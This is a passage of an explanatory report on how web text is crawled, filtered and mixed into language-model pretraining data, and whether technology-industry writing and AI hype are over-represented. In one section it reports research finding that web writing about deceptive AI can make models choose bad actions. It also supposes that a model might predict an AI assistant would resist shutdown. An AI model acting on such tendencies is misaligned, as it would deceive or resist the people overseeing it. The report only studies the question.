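# Technology-industry writing and AI hype in language-model pretraining data

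## How training text is assembled and what over-representation means

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn mostly from text that people wrote for other purposes. Developers gather this text into a corpus, which can contain trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). Most of it comes from the public web, where technology companies, software developers and bloggers who follow the industry publish a lot. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they have also written a lot about AI. Some of that is AI hype text, meaning writing that promotes AI or claims more for it than the evidence at the time supported.

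Some researchers suspect that this material biases a model's default view, the position it expresses when the user has given no opinion, role or instruction to follow. A chatbot might then favour the industry's side on AI's benefits, regulation or risks without anyone at the developer intending it. Others worry instead that the web holds so much alarming text about AI that models learn bad behaviour from it.

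Training has two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across the whole corpus. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions, since web pages contain both patterns. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give it example answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then pairs of answers with one marked as better (preference optimization, commonly direct preference optimization, or DPO). Many add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones.

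The first phase of training uses far more text than the second. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) first trained experimental models on 550 billion tokens, nearly all from the web. Their fine-tuning then used about 4 billion tokens from 2.15 million conversations, and their preference optimization used 270,000 pairs of answers. Web writing therefore enters mainly in the first phase, and the second phase can strengthen or undo its influence.

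### From web page to corpus

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step of building a family of models at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. The process resembles those of other open projects.

Assembling training text from the web begins with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves copies. Ettinger and colleagues took their web pages from 104 releases of Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive, up to the end of 2024. Software then extracted the readable text from each page's code. Simple rules removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and anything without English text.

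The archive holds many copies of the same page from different dates, and many articles that appear on several sites with only the header or footer changed. The team next removed exact copies, then near-copies, then long passages that recurred across the collection. This matters especially for promotional writing. A press release reposted word for word on two hundred sites counts two hundred times before deduplication and roughly once after it, though two hundred rewritten versions would mostly remain.

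| Stage of the Olmo 3 web data | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| After the simple rules | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

The last drop in the table comes from selection. A quality filter, in this case a small classifier, scored every page, and another classifier sorted the pages into 24 topics. Dividing each topic into 20 quality levels gave 480 bins, and the team had to decide how much to take from each. To set the balance between topics, they trained many tiny models on different blends and used the results to predict which blend would do best on a set of test tasks. The blend they chose had a much larger share of science, technology and software development than the web pages it was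 drawn from. They chose it for its predicted test scores, and opinions about technology played no part in the decision.

Finally, the team added curated sources. Common Crawl pages make up 76.1% of the tokens in the finished mix, academic PDFs 13.6%, program code 6.9%, mathematical web pages 2.6% and Wikipedia only 0.04%.

Other teams order the steps differently and use different sources. *CuraWeb* (2026) removed exact copies near the start, before blocking spam sites, and this cut the collection from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. A figure such as "the filter kept a fifth of the web" therefore means little without the step it refers to. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) trained its model on English and Chinese web pages up to October 2025, along with code, PDFs and a large amount of synthetic (machine-written) text. Its web data covers nearly three years of commentary written after ChatGPT's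 release, compared with two for Olmo 3.

Dating that commentary within a corpus is hard because a crawl date records only when a program saved the page, which may be years after someone wrote it. *CORTEX* (2026) compares five pipelines and shows that only CORTEX itself extracts details such as a page's publication date.

### Open and secret corpora

Anyone can download C4, which Google researchers built, Dolma, the Allen Institute's series of corpora, or DCLM and FineWeb, two large collections drawn from Common Crawl alone. Researchers can therefore count what these corpora contain. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, built tools to count and search ten corpora, including C4 with its 365 million documents. They complained that such datasets usually come with a description of how they were made but no documentation of what they contain. Wettig, Lo and colleagues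 (2025) made the same complaint about FineWeb and DCLM in *Organize the Web*. The availability of a corpus does not mean that anyone has examined it for views on AI.

Outsiders cannot inspect the training text of the leading commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness and found training data among the most opaque areas. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, though both the indicators and the set of companies had changed. The training text of downloadable models is often unavailable too, because a company can release a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) without releasing the text.

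*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) recalls that companies used to disclose more about their training data, and attributes their secrecy to competitive advantage and legal liability. Anthropic, for example, settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Disclosure laws have so far produced mostly broad descriptions. According to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026), OpenAI's California statement lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. Orr adds that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own crawlers, and that outsiders do not know how these select pages.

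Almost everything measurable about training text therefore concerns open corpora. These represent the web portion of a commercial corpus reasonably well, because both draw on the same public web, but they are a poor substitute for its licensed archives, user conversations and synthetic text. Nobody outside the companies knows how large those portions are.

### Topic, author and stance

The complaint that "tech is all over the training data" could mean that technology is a large topic, that technology workers are a large share of the authors, or that favourable views of AI are a large share of the stances. A text's stance is whether it is for, against or neutral on a stated question. People confuse these claims and often use evidence for one to support another. Three invented corpora of 100 pages each show how much the three can differ.

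| | Pages about technology | Pages by technology workers | Pages taking a view on AI | Favourable views among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 40 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Corpus B | 5 | 40 | 5 | 1 |
| Corpus C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Corpus A is full of phone reviews and printer repair guides by journalists and hobbyists, and its few pages of opinion about AI are mostly negative. In corpus B, software engineers write about hiking, sourdough and their children. Corpus C contains hardly any writing about technology or by engineers, yet four of its five opinions about AI are favourable, perhaps because business reporters wrote them.

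In Corpus C, the share of favourable pages also depends on the denominator. They make up 80% of the pages that express a view on AI but only 4% of the whole corpus. The 80% seems more likely to matter when a model answers a question about AI, because those pages resemble the question. This is a guess about how models learn, and counting pages cannot confirm it.

Existing tools for labelling web pages mostly don't record whether a page favours its subject. Wettig and colleagues label each page by topic and, separately, by format, meaning its style, intent and venue. The two labels are almost independent, scoring about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete redundancy). A company's press release for a new chatbot and a personal blog post denouncing it would share a topic and differ in format, but neither label would show which one supports the chatbot.

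### Over-represented compared with what

In the 200-billion-token sample that Wettig and colleagues labelled, the category Science & Technology accounts for 4.1%. Nothing in that number shows whether it is a lot. Over-representation means a larger share of the corpus than in a stated comparison group, so it comes down to a ratio:

over-representation = share in the corpus ÷ share in the comparison group

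A result above 1 means over-represented, and a different comparison group can turn the same corpus from over-represented to under-represented.

For claims about authors, the natural comparison is with the population. If technology workers wrote 20% of the pages and made up 5% of the population, they would be over-represented by a factor of 4. Some over-representation is almost unavoidable, because people who work at computers write more web pages than bus drivers do.

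For claims about stance, public opinion is the obvious baseline, and it suits anyone who thinks a chatbot's default view should resemble what most people believe. The comparison is rough, though, because surveys count each person once, whereas a corpus is counted in pages, and one company can publish thousands of them.

Expert opinion is a better standard than public opinion when a question has a right answer that the public may get wrong. Most of the disagreement is then about who counts as an expert. Many of the people who know AI best work for companies that sell it, and on regulation, lawyers and economists have as good a claim to expertise as engineers.

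The last group is everything written about AI. Comparing a corpus with this group isolates the effect of crawlers and filters. If both have the same balance of views, then building the corpus added no tilt, however much that balance differs from the polls. No one has a copy of everything written, so the practical substitute is to compare a filtered corpus with the raw crawl, which is itself a selection.

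Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60% of the texts about AI in a corpus are favourable, compared with 40% of the public, 75% of experts and 60% of all writing on the subject. Favourable views are then over-represented relative to the public (a ratio of 1.5), under-represented relative to experts (0.8) and proportionate to what people have written (1.0). People using different baselines could therefore disagree about whether the corpus is biased, even if they all calculated correctly.

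### The suspicion of a pro-AI tilt and its opposite

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) present recent evidence of a tilt toward AI, and they are careful about comparison groups. They gave 11 models 100 requests for advice that did not mention AI, such as a request for the five best investment sectors at present. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first. They call this prominence rather than bias, because no authoritative list specifies how often AI should appear.

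For salaries, they could measure the models' error. Using US government records, they matched AI jobs with similar non-AI jobs and asked the models to estimate the pay. The models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for the non-AI jobs. This can defensibly be called bias because the estimates are compared with reported wages.

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that this pattern may arise because public discourse and training data tie AI to growth and future value. Other possible contributors are instructions telling a model it is an AI assistant, post-training that rewards ambitious or agreeable answers, and the model-written text now being published on the web. They tested none of these explanations, though the training-data one is plausible because companies have an incentive to publish good news about their products.

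Tice and colleagues start from the opposite worry. Web text about AI includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers on systems that deceive their makers. If such descriptions predominate, a model playing an AI assistant may behave the same way. In their tests, which offered a good and a bad course of action, a base model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad one 45% of the time. A model trained on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed chose it 31% of the time. This is good evidence that ordinary web writing about AI can make a model behave worse. But the tests did not count hostile and friendly pages, so they don't show which kind predominates.

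The two worries can both be right, since they concern different questions. A model might recommend AI start-ups to everyone and also predict that an AI assistant would resist being switched off. A single text can contribute to both problems. A page predicting that machines will outthink humanity within five years may be an investor's pitch or a plea for a ban, and it may overstate what AI can do in either case. The label "pro-AI" is too vague for counting texts unless it specifies the question on which a text takes a side.

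### The chain from website to answer

For industry writing to tilt a default view through the corpus, six things have to happen in turn.

1. Collection: crawlers gather more writing from technology companies, workers and enthusiasts than the chosen comparison group would warrant.
2. Filtering: deduplication, quality filters and the choice of blend preserve that excess or add to it.
3. Content about AI: the surviving text takes a favourable stance on the question at issue. A corpus stuffed with programming tutorials could pass the first two steps and fail here.
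4. Learning: the model absorbs the balance of views along with the facts, and draws on it when no user has hinted at an opinion.
5. Post-training: the tendency survives fine-tuning and preference optimization, which may target it directly or never touch it.
6. Answer: it shows up in replies to ordinary questions, by comparison with a stated standard.

Counting can settle the first three links in the chain for an open corpus. The fourth and fifth need experiments that change the training data and hold everything else fixed. The sixth is the easiest to study because it only requires questioning finished models, but its results are also the easiest to over-interpret. The chain predicts pro-AI answers, but post-training could produce the same answers from a balanced corpus.

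## Which websites and forums are collected

Of the six links in the chain, collection has been measured the most. But the most detailed counts describe C4, whose pages come from a single Common Crawl snapshot taken in April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. These counts show which kinds of site went into early models, but they don't cover later AI commentary.

### The sites in C4

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) breaks down C4's 156 billion tokens by website. Google's patent archive was the largest source. Wikipedia, newspapers such as the New York Times, open-access journals and the investment site Fool.com also ranked high. Companies write most patents, and nearly all patents are about technology, but hardly any contain an opinion on whether AI is good for society.

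The team also looked up the server location of 175,000 pages. Just over half (51.3%) were in the United States, and India had only 3.4% as many pages as the US despite its tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is a rough guide to where authors live, because many sites use servers in other countries. But crawled pages often include no information about their authors, so researchers have few other ways to estimate this.

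The Washington Post (2023) sorted C4's sites into categories, with help from the Allen Institute and the web analytics company SimilarWeb. Business and industrial sites came first with 16% of the categorized tokens, technology second with 15%, and news third. More than half a million personal blogs accounted for 3.8%. These percentages exclude about a third of the sites, which had no category, mostly because they no longer existed.

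The 15% figure probably overstates how much of C4 was about technology. Each site had one label for all its pages, and six of the top ten technology sites, including Medium, Google Sites and SlideShare, host material by anyone on any subject. The Post found pages for a judo club and a Catholic preschool on Google Sites. The business category also contains a lot of corporate publicity. Two of its top ten sites, PRWeb and Marketwired, distribute companies' press releases. The Post did not measure how much of the category was promotional.

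A single writer contributes very little to a corpus this large. In *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI chatbots sound smart*, Simon Willison (2023) used the Post's search tool to look up his own long-running blog about software. It had 189,767 tokens, about 0.0001% of C4, and ranked 106,649th among some 15 million sites, in the top 1%. About 8,000 blogs of that size would make up 1% of the corpus.

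Large publishers don't dominate C4. Elazar and colleagues found that nytimes.com, the site with the most pages in it, supplied less than 0.05% of them. A later sample of Common Crawl is also spread across many sites. Wettig and colleagues counted 18,500 sites with more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million with fewer. If the industry's writing is over-represented in the crawl, it must be because thousands of sites publish similar things, since no one company's blog could supply enough pages.

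### Newer counts of the crawl

*Data, Data Everywhere*, by Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA (2024), seems to report the opposite result. The team trained classifiers to label web pages and ran them on all of the more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots available up to August 2023. Homepages (of organizations, products and individuals), news articles and blogs made up over 65% of the documents. Finance, law and science were among the least common subjects.

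Much of the conflict with the Post's figures comes from what each study counted. The Post measured tokens in a filtered corpus, where one long page counts for more than many short ones, while Parmar and colleagues counted documents. NVIDIA's classifier also treated science and technology separately. It had categories for computers and electronics and for the internet and telecoms, and the team listed neither among the scarce subjects. The classifier also made mistakes, matching human labels on about 78% of test pages.

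The NVIDIA result counts against the idea that the web is full of technical expertise, but it is consistent with a web full of marketing, since a product's homepage is marketing. Promotional pages can also survive filtering. In *FLUX* (2026), a filtered corpus, product pages make up 14.4% of the text, almost as much as tutorials. However, most products are not AI, and a category that groups software firms with dentists and choirs cannot show how much of the marketing comes from the technology industry.

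The more recent *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compares a random sample of one billion tokens from the September 2025 crawl with the million websites that Chrome users visit most. The mix of categories was similar, except that the crawl had a smaller share of adult sites. Among the popular sites, shopping was the largest category at 18.6%, while business, education, entertainment and technology each made up between 7.6% and 10.5%. The technology category is itself mixed. It includes file sharing, and its most typical keywords include "download", "apk" (an Android app file) and "spotify".

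The crawl does not seem to over-represent technology much compared with what people visit, but it may compared with hand-picked text. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) describes a Polish training corpus whose Common Crawl portion had a larger share of news and technology than the curated portion, which leaned towards law, science and the humanities.

The crawler could still favour the industry through the way it chooses pages. Common Crawl cannot fetch everything, so it ranks sites mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily other sites reach them through links:

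centrality of a site = sum, over all other sites, of 1 ÷ (number of links on the shortest path to it)

A site with direct links from 100 others gets 100 points from them, plus half a point for every site two links away. Technology bloggers might gain from this rule if they link to one another more than most people do. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) compared the rankings with a program's scores for technology content. On English-language sites the correlation was 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The correlation for science content was slightly higher, at 0.20. Higher-ranked sites thus tend to have slightly more technology content, but the effect is weak and not specific to technology.

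Ostendorff, who works for Common Crawl's foundation, also estimated that the early 2024 crawl missed 58 million pages that a quality filter would have kept, even though the crawler already had their addresses. About four-fifths of the sites had no label, but news publishers and scholarly archives were prominent among those he could classify.

### Forums and archives that developers add

Model developers have often added sources they considered especially useful, and many of these came from places where programmers gather. OpenAI built WebText, the corpus for its 2019 model GPT-2, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated highly. Reddit users' tastes therefore determined which pages were included, though they wrote few of them. OpenAI kept WebText private, but a public imitation called OpenWebText has 8 million documents and 7.8 billion tokens.

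The Pile, an open corpus from 2020, added material directly from Hacker News (a discussion site run by the start-up investor Y Combinator), the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, the code-hosting site GitHub, and arXiv, where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers. Parmar and colleagues later reused some of this material and reported token counts, so the amount can be compared with that of ordinary web text.

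| Part of NVIDIA's English collection | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, with some smaller conversation sets | 59.1 | 4.8% |
| arXiv | 18.7 | 1.5% |
| Pages linked on Reddit (OpenWebText2) | 14.0 | 1.1% |
| Stack Exchange | 9.8 | 0.8% |
| Wikipedia | 4.3 | 0.4% |
| Whole collection | 1,219 | 100% |

The same text makes up a share several times as large in the Pile, which has only about 286 billion tokens. When developers repeat a source they value, it also has more influence than its size suggests. Elazar and colleagues found that over 60% of the Pile's documents were duplicates, which they attributed to deliberate repetition.

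Their best-known figure for arXiv is that it supplies more than 12% of RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the training data for Meta's LLaMA model. Their text calls this a share of documents, but the accompanying chart counts tokens. That share of all RedPajama's tokens would be about 123 billion, more than six times the arXiv text in NVIDIA's collection. The percentage probably covers only the part of RedPajama with recorded web addresses.

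Code collections also contain developers' prose. Parmar and colleagues used 212 billion tokens from The Stack, a collection of public GitHub projects. Markdown, the format programmers use for project descriptions and manuals, accounted for 20.3 billion of those tokens, second only to JavaScript and twice as many as came from Stack Exchange. Some of this text will be promotional, since developers use a project's front page to persuade people to use the project, but nobody has reported how much.

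It is safe to guess from the sites' purposes that most people who publish on GitHub write software and most arXiv authors are researchers. Reddit is much broader, and Stack Exchange has sections on cooking and parenting as well as programming. The corpora contain little demographic information about the writers. NVIDIA's team, for example, replaced Reddit usernames with random strings. Surveys of a forum's members would not show how much of the text each group wrote, because a small minority may write most of the posts. The share of this text that technology workers wrote is therefore unknown.

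These additions matter less in some newer corpora. The Olmo 3 mix, for example, leaves less than 1% for forums and similar sources, although the crawl can still include forum pages.

### How sites refuse crawlers

A website can ask crawlers to stay away by placing a text file called robots.txt at its main address. The file names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it should not visit. Two lines are enough to turn away CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, from a whole site:

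```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

OpenAI's crawler for training data is GPTBot and Anthropic's is ClaudeBot, and a site can use its robots.txt file to admit one while refusing the other. The file is only a request, which a crawler's operator can ignore, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it.

Blocking a crawler also does not remove the copies it has already collected. In FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational pages, over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from addresses that Common Crawl is no longer allowed to visit. A developer who trains on old snapshots still gets that text. Blocking therefore mostly affects recent writing, which includes nearly everything about chatbots.

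The refusals spread quickly after OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind three training corpora. Within a year, new restrictions covered at least 5% of all tokens in C4 and at least 28% of tokens from its most actively maintained sources. According to *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026), the same audit found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains with the most tokens but on only 3.4% of a random sample.

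Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar pattern among the million most visited sites in September 2025.

| Group of sites | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Million most visited | 10.6% |
| Thousand most visited | 25.2% |
| Shopping sites | 4.0% |
| Education sites | 9.0% |
| News outlets with a reliability rating | 34.2% |
| News outlets rated high for factual reporting | 55.4% |
| News outlets rated low for factual reporting | 3.7% |

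The ratings come from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets. Figures for "the news" depend heavily on which outlets a study includes. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2025) found that about 75% of the large publishers they studied had blocked AI crawlers at some point from mid-2023. Publishers that blocked crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly visits within six weeks, which may have been one reason some reversed the decision in 2024.

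Blocking also varies with the politics of a site's audience. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sorted 15,200 sites by whether Democrats or Republicans had shared their links on Twitter. Of the sites with a balanced audience, 18.5% blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7% of the strongly partisan sites on either side. In September 2022, before the wave of blocking, both groups blocked Common Crawl's crawler at nearly the same low rate.

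Strongly partisan sites' share of the tokens in FineWeb rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025, by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's count, which is the direction the blocking would predict. They do not claim that blocking caused the change, and partisan sites may have published more. The size of the shift is also uncertain. The same paper reports that partisan text rose by 54.6% on the left and 43.5% on the right after 2023, and it doesn't explain the discrepancy with the first figures. Still, the finding makes it plausible that thousands of separate decisions by website owners can alter the balance of views in a corpus without any developer choosing the result.

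### Whether news withdraws while company blogs stay

Journalists write much of the independent reporting on the AI industry, and news publishers are withdrawing their sites from web crawls. Technology companies want as many readers as possible, human or machine. If news sites leave while company blogs stay, the companies' share of the remaining text about AI should rise.

There is decent evidence that news is being withdrawn from web crawls. Common Crawl keeps a news archive separate from its main crawl, which Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) processed in full in *Infini-News*. The archive peaked at 18.1 million articles in November 2022 and shrank noticeably from mid-2023, when publishers began to block the crawler. Lazzaroni and colleagues do not conclude that blocking caused the decline, because they did not check it site by site, but they warn that later years may under-represent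 the outlets that block.

For *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of start-ups backed by Y Combinator that sell software and services to businesses or work in finance. In October 2026 they read the robots.txt rules of 569 company websites, including the rules for blog pages. Only 18 sites (3.2%) blocked any crawler that collects training data, and 11 (1.9%) blocked GPTBot. Most of the files (82%) did not mention AI crawlers.

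The researchers have a commercial interest in the topic because they sell a service that measures how visible companies are in AI answers, but they fixed their method in advance and released the data. Their sample leaves out large technology companies, and blogs with a separate web address may follow different rules. Still, the gap between 1.9% of these start-ups and 34.2% of rated news outlets is too large for these details to explain.

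But start-ups that leave their sites open to AI training are doing what almost all other website owners do, whatever their motives. Lawenda checked 3.4 million sites with Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German addresses in October 2026 and found that between 0.7% and 3.8% opted out, depending on the country. Many of these opt-outs were not the owners' decision. In the Czech Republic, 78% came from default settings chosen by web platforms and hosting companies.

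An invented example shows how this weakens the argument. Suppose a crawl contains 100 pages about AI, with 40 from news outlets, 20 from technology companies and 40 from hobbyists, academics and campaign groups. If half the news pages disappear, 80 pages remain. The companies' share rises from 20% to 25%, and the share from hobbyists, academics and campaign groups rises by the same factor, from 40% to 50%. Whether the corpus becomes more favourable to AI depends on what all these groups write and how critical the missing journalism was.

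*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) lists the largest sites that drop out of a training corpus when its builders honour sites' refusals. The list includes Wired, Forbes and Business Insider, which all cover the technology industry closely, as well as the BBC, the New York Times and stackexchange.com. The listed news sites held about 1 billion tokens in total. Medical sites were the biggest loss, at about 10 billion.

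Commercial developers may not face the same shortage. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that sites including the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde admitted OpenAI's crawlers while refusing its competitors'. They attribute this to licensing agreements. A corpus built from Common Crawl could therefore lose reporting that OpenAI still receives, so the shift in an open corpus may be larger than the shift in ChatGPT's training data.

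No published study appears to have measured this for writing about AI. To do so, researchers would have to find the pages about AI in crawls from before and after mid-2023, sort them by type of publisher, and match each site with its robots.txt history. Common Crawl keeps dated copies of those files, and the news archive that Lazzaroni and colleagues processed is searchable by phrase. The list of sites would have to come from somewhere other than Common Crawl, because sites that block the crawler tend not to appear on Common Crawl's list. When Lawenda compared that list for Slovakia with a random sample from the national registry, it missed about a third of the opt-outs.

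## What quality filters keep and discard

Quality filters discard far more text than crawler blocking does. Rating billions of pages with a large language model would cost too much, so developers usually train a small classifier on examples of good text and run it on every page. The filters behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, both widely used, were trained on very different examples.

### How FineWeb-Edu scores a page

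Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, wanted text with educational value. They asked Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 by adding up points:

1. The page has some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also has advertisements and promotional material.
2. It covers matters relevant to education, though perhaps superficially or in a disorganized way.
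3. It is coherent and introduces concepts from school curricula, possibly with some extraneous material.
4. It resembles a textbook chapter or tutorial and has little irrelevant content.
5. It is outstanding for teaching children and has nothing non-educational in it.

The instructions specified school level because the team did not want Llama to favour highly technical pages, such as summaries of research papers.

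The team then trained a small classifier to imitate these ratings. It turns a page into a list of numbers that represent its content, and combines them using learned weights:

score = weight₁ × number₁ + weight₂ × number₂ + … + a constant

The team fitted the weights to 410,000 of Llama's ratings and tested the result on the other 50,000. The classifier scored 82% on F1, a measure that penalizes both wrongly kept and wrongly rejected pages. The team then scored all of FineWeb, rounded each score to a whole number, and kept pages that scored 3 or more. This left 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion.

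Suppose an AI start-up publishes a press release about its funding and a blog post that explains how neural networks learn and ends with a sales pitch. Going by the rubric, the press release would score 0 or 1 and be discarded. The blog post could score 3 and be kept, since a page can earn three points despite some extraneous material.

### How the DCLM filter scores a page

For DCLM, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, used fastText, a simple and very fast kind of classifier that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were positive examples, which came from two sources:

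- OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, mostly conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4
- popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations

The team trained the classifier on equal numbers of positive examples and random web pages. The classifier scores each new page by how closely it resembles the positive examples, and the team kept the top 10%.

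Li and colleagues chose these positive examples because models trained on the filtered text scored higher on a set of 22 tasks. The score was 41.0, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, compared with 35.7 when the positive examples came from Wikipedia and 34.7 when they were pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for picking training text.

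*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that quality filters that use examples of good text work largely by discarding bad text, and that the text they keep is not necessarily close to those examples. Anyone who wants to know whether a filter favours technology therefore has to examine the text it keeps, not only the examples.

### More science, but not much more software

Wettig and colleagues did this with WebOrganizer, the tool behind the topic and format labels described earlier. They defined 24 topics and 24 formats and had a very large model, Llama 3.1 405B, label a sample of pages. They then trained two small classifiers, one for topics and one for formats, to copy its labels. They ran both on 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text already cleaned with simple rules and deduplication.

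The small classifiers agreed with the large model on 93.5% of topic labels and 91.8% of format labels. These figures somewhat overstate the classifiers' accuracy because they cover only the pages on which the large model was at least 75% confident (86% of pages for topics and 79% for formats). They also measure agreement with another model, not with people.

Wettig and colleagues next scored the 200 billion tokens with each filter and kept the 30 billion that scored highest. This makes the two filters equally strict, so the results differ somewhat from the published FineWeb-Edu and DCLM corpora. Four of the 24 topics relate to technology.

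| Topic, as a share of tokens | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science & Technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Software | 2.7% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Software Development | 2.2% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Hardware | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| All four | 11.1% | 22.4% | 17.2% |
| All except Science & Technology | 7.0% | 6.6% | 8.8% |

The four topics' combined share of the text is 2.0 times its unfiltered level after FineWeb-Edu (22.4 ÷ 11.1) and 1.5 times after DCLM. These ratios are weaker evidence that filters favour technology than they appear, because the Science & Technology category also includes physics, chemistry, biology, environmental science and mathematics. Without this category, the ratio is 0.9 for FineWeb-Edu and 1.3 for DCLM. Both filters increase the share of programming pages and reduce the share of pages about using software or buying gadgets.

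Penedo and colleagues found something similar with a different method. They trained one model on FineWeb and another on FineWeb-Edu, then measured each model's perplexity (lower means better prediction) on various texts. The FineWeb-Edu model did much better on arXiv papers (23.4 against 32.3) and slightly better on GitHub code (5.2 against 5.6), but slightly worse on Wikipedia articles about computing (16.1 against 15.6).

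Much writing about AI probably falls outside these four topics. WebOrganizer classifies investment and corporate communication as Finance & Business, whose share falls from 7.5% to 3.7% after filtering with FineWeb-Edu and to 5.9% with DCLM. It classifies legislation and social issues as Politics, whose share rises from 7.9% to 8.5% with FineWeb-Edu and to 12.4% with DCLM. An essay on AI regulation would therefore tend to survive filtering more often than a pitch to investors.

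Much of FineWeb-Edu's benefit comes from the shift towards science. When Wettig and colleagues trained a model on randomly chosen pages with the same mix of topics and formats as the FineWeb-Edu selection, they got 84% of the filter's average improvement. The same test for DCLM gave only 35%, so that filter depends more on which pages it picks within each topic and format.

The best mix also depends on the test. For MMLU, a set of exam questions on many academic subjects, the predicted best mix had 26.3% Science & Technology. For HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations, it had 2.3%, and the largest share was Home & Hobbies at 16.5%. Tuning a mix to exam scores therefore favours science, and the Olmo 3 blend, also chosen for test scores, shifted towards science too.

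### Less promotion and, with DCLM, more forum talk

If filters favoured the technology industry's own publicity, the formats that companies use should grow. They shrink.

| Format, as a share of tokens | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News articles by journalists | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
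| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Essays and other long nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Knowledge articles, such as Wikipedia's | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| News from organizations | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |

News from organizations means press releases and official blog posts. It includes those from companies, universities, governments and charities, so the numbers for companies alone could be different.

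Because both filters kept 30 of 200 billion tokens, or 15%, the table also gives the chance that a piece of text survives:

chance of survival = 15% × share after filtering ÷ share before filtering

The FineWeb-Edu filter keeps about 11% of news from organizations, and the DCLM filter keeps under 3%. For product pages, the rates are about 5% and 4%. FineWeb-Edu keeps 8% of text from comment sections and forums, while DCLM keeps 22%, which is unsurprising for a filter trained partly on Reddit posts.

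Journalism also declines after filtering, which matters because many news sites already refuse crawlers. Before filtering, there were 38 tokens of organizations' own news for every 100 tokens of journalism. FineWeb-Edu leaves this ratio almost unchanged at 39, while DCLM reduces the amount of both and lowers the ratio to 15.

The writing that gains share under DCLM's filter is mostly by individuals. Personal blogs, comment sections and long nonfiction together rise from 37.8% of the text to 49.4%. If a model trained on this text picked up enthusiasm for technology, the enthusiasm would more likely come from bloggers and forum users than from corporate announcements.

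Developers also combine the two filters. *SmolLM2* (2025) uses 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM for its English web text because this mix did well on both academic and common-sense tests. It describes DCLM as the more conversational corpus. If the shares in the table carried over, comment sections would make up about 7.6% of the mix, close to their share before filtering, but product pages would still drop to 3.6%.

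### Whose writing passes

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) uses what website owners write about themselves to learn about authors, whom topic and format labels don't identify. The dataset covers 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, collected from crawls between 2020 and 2023, and includes one other page from each site for testing filters.

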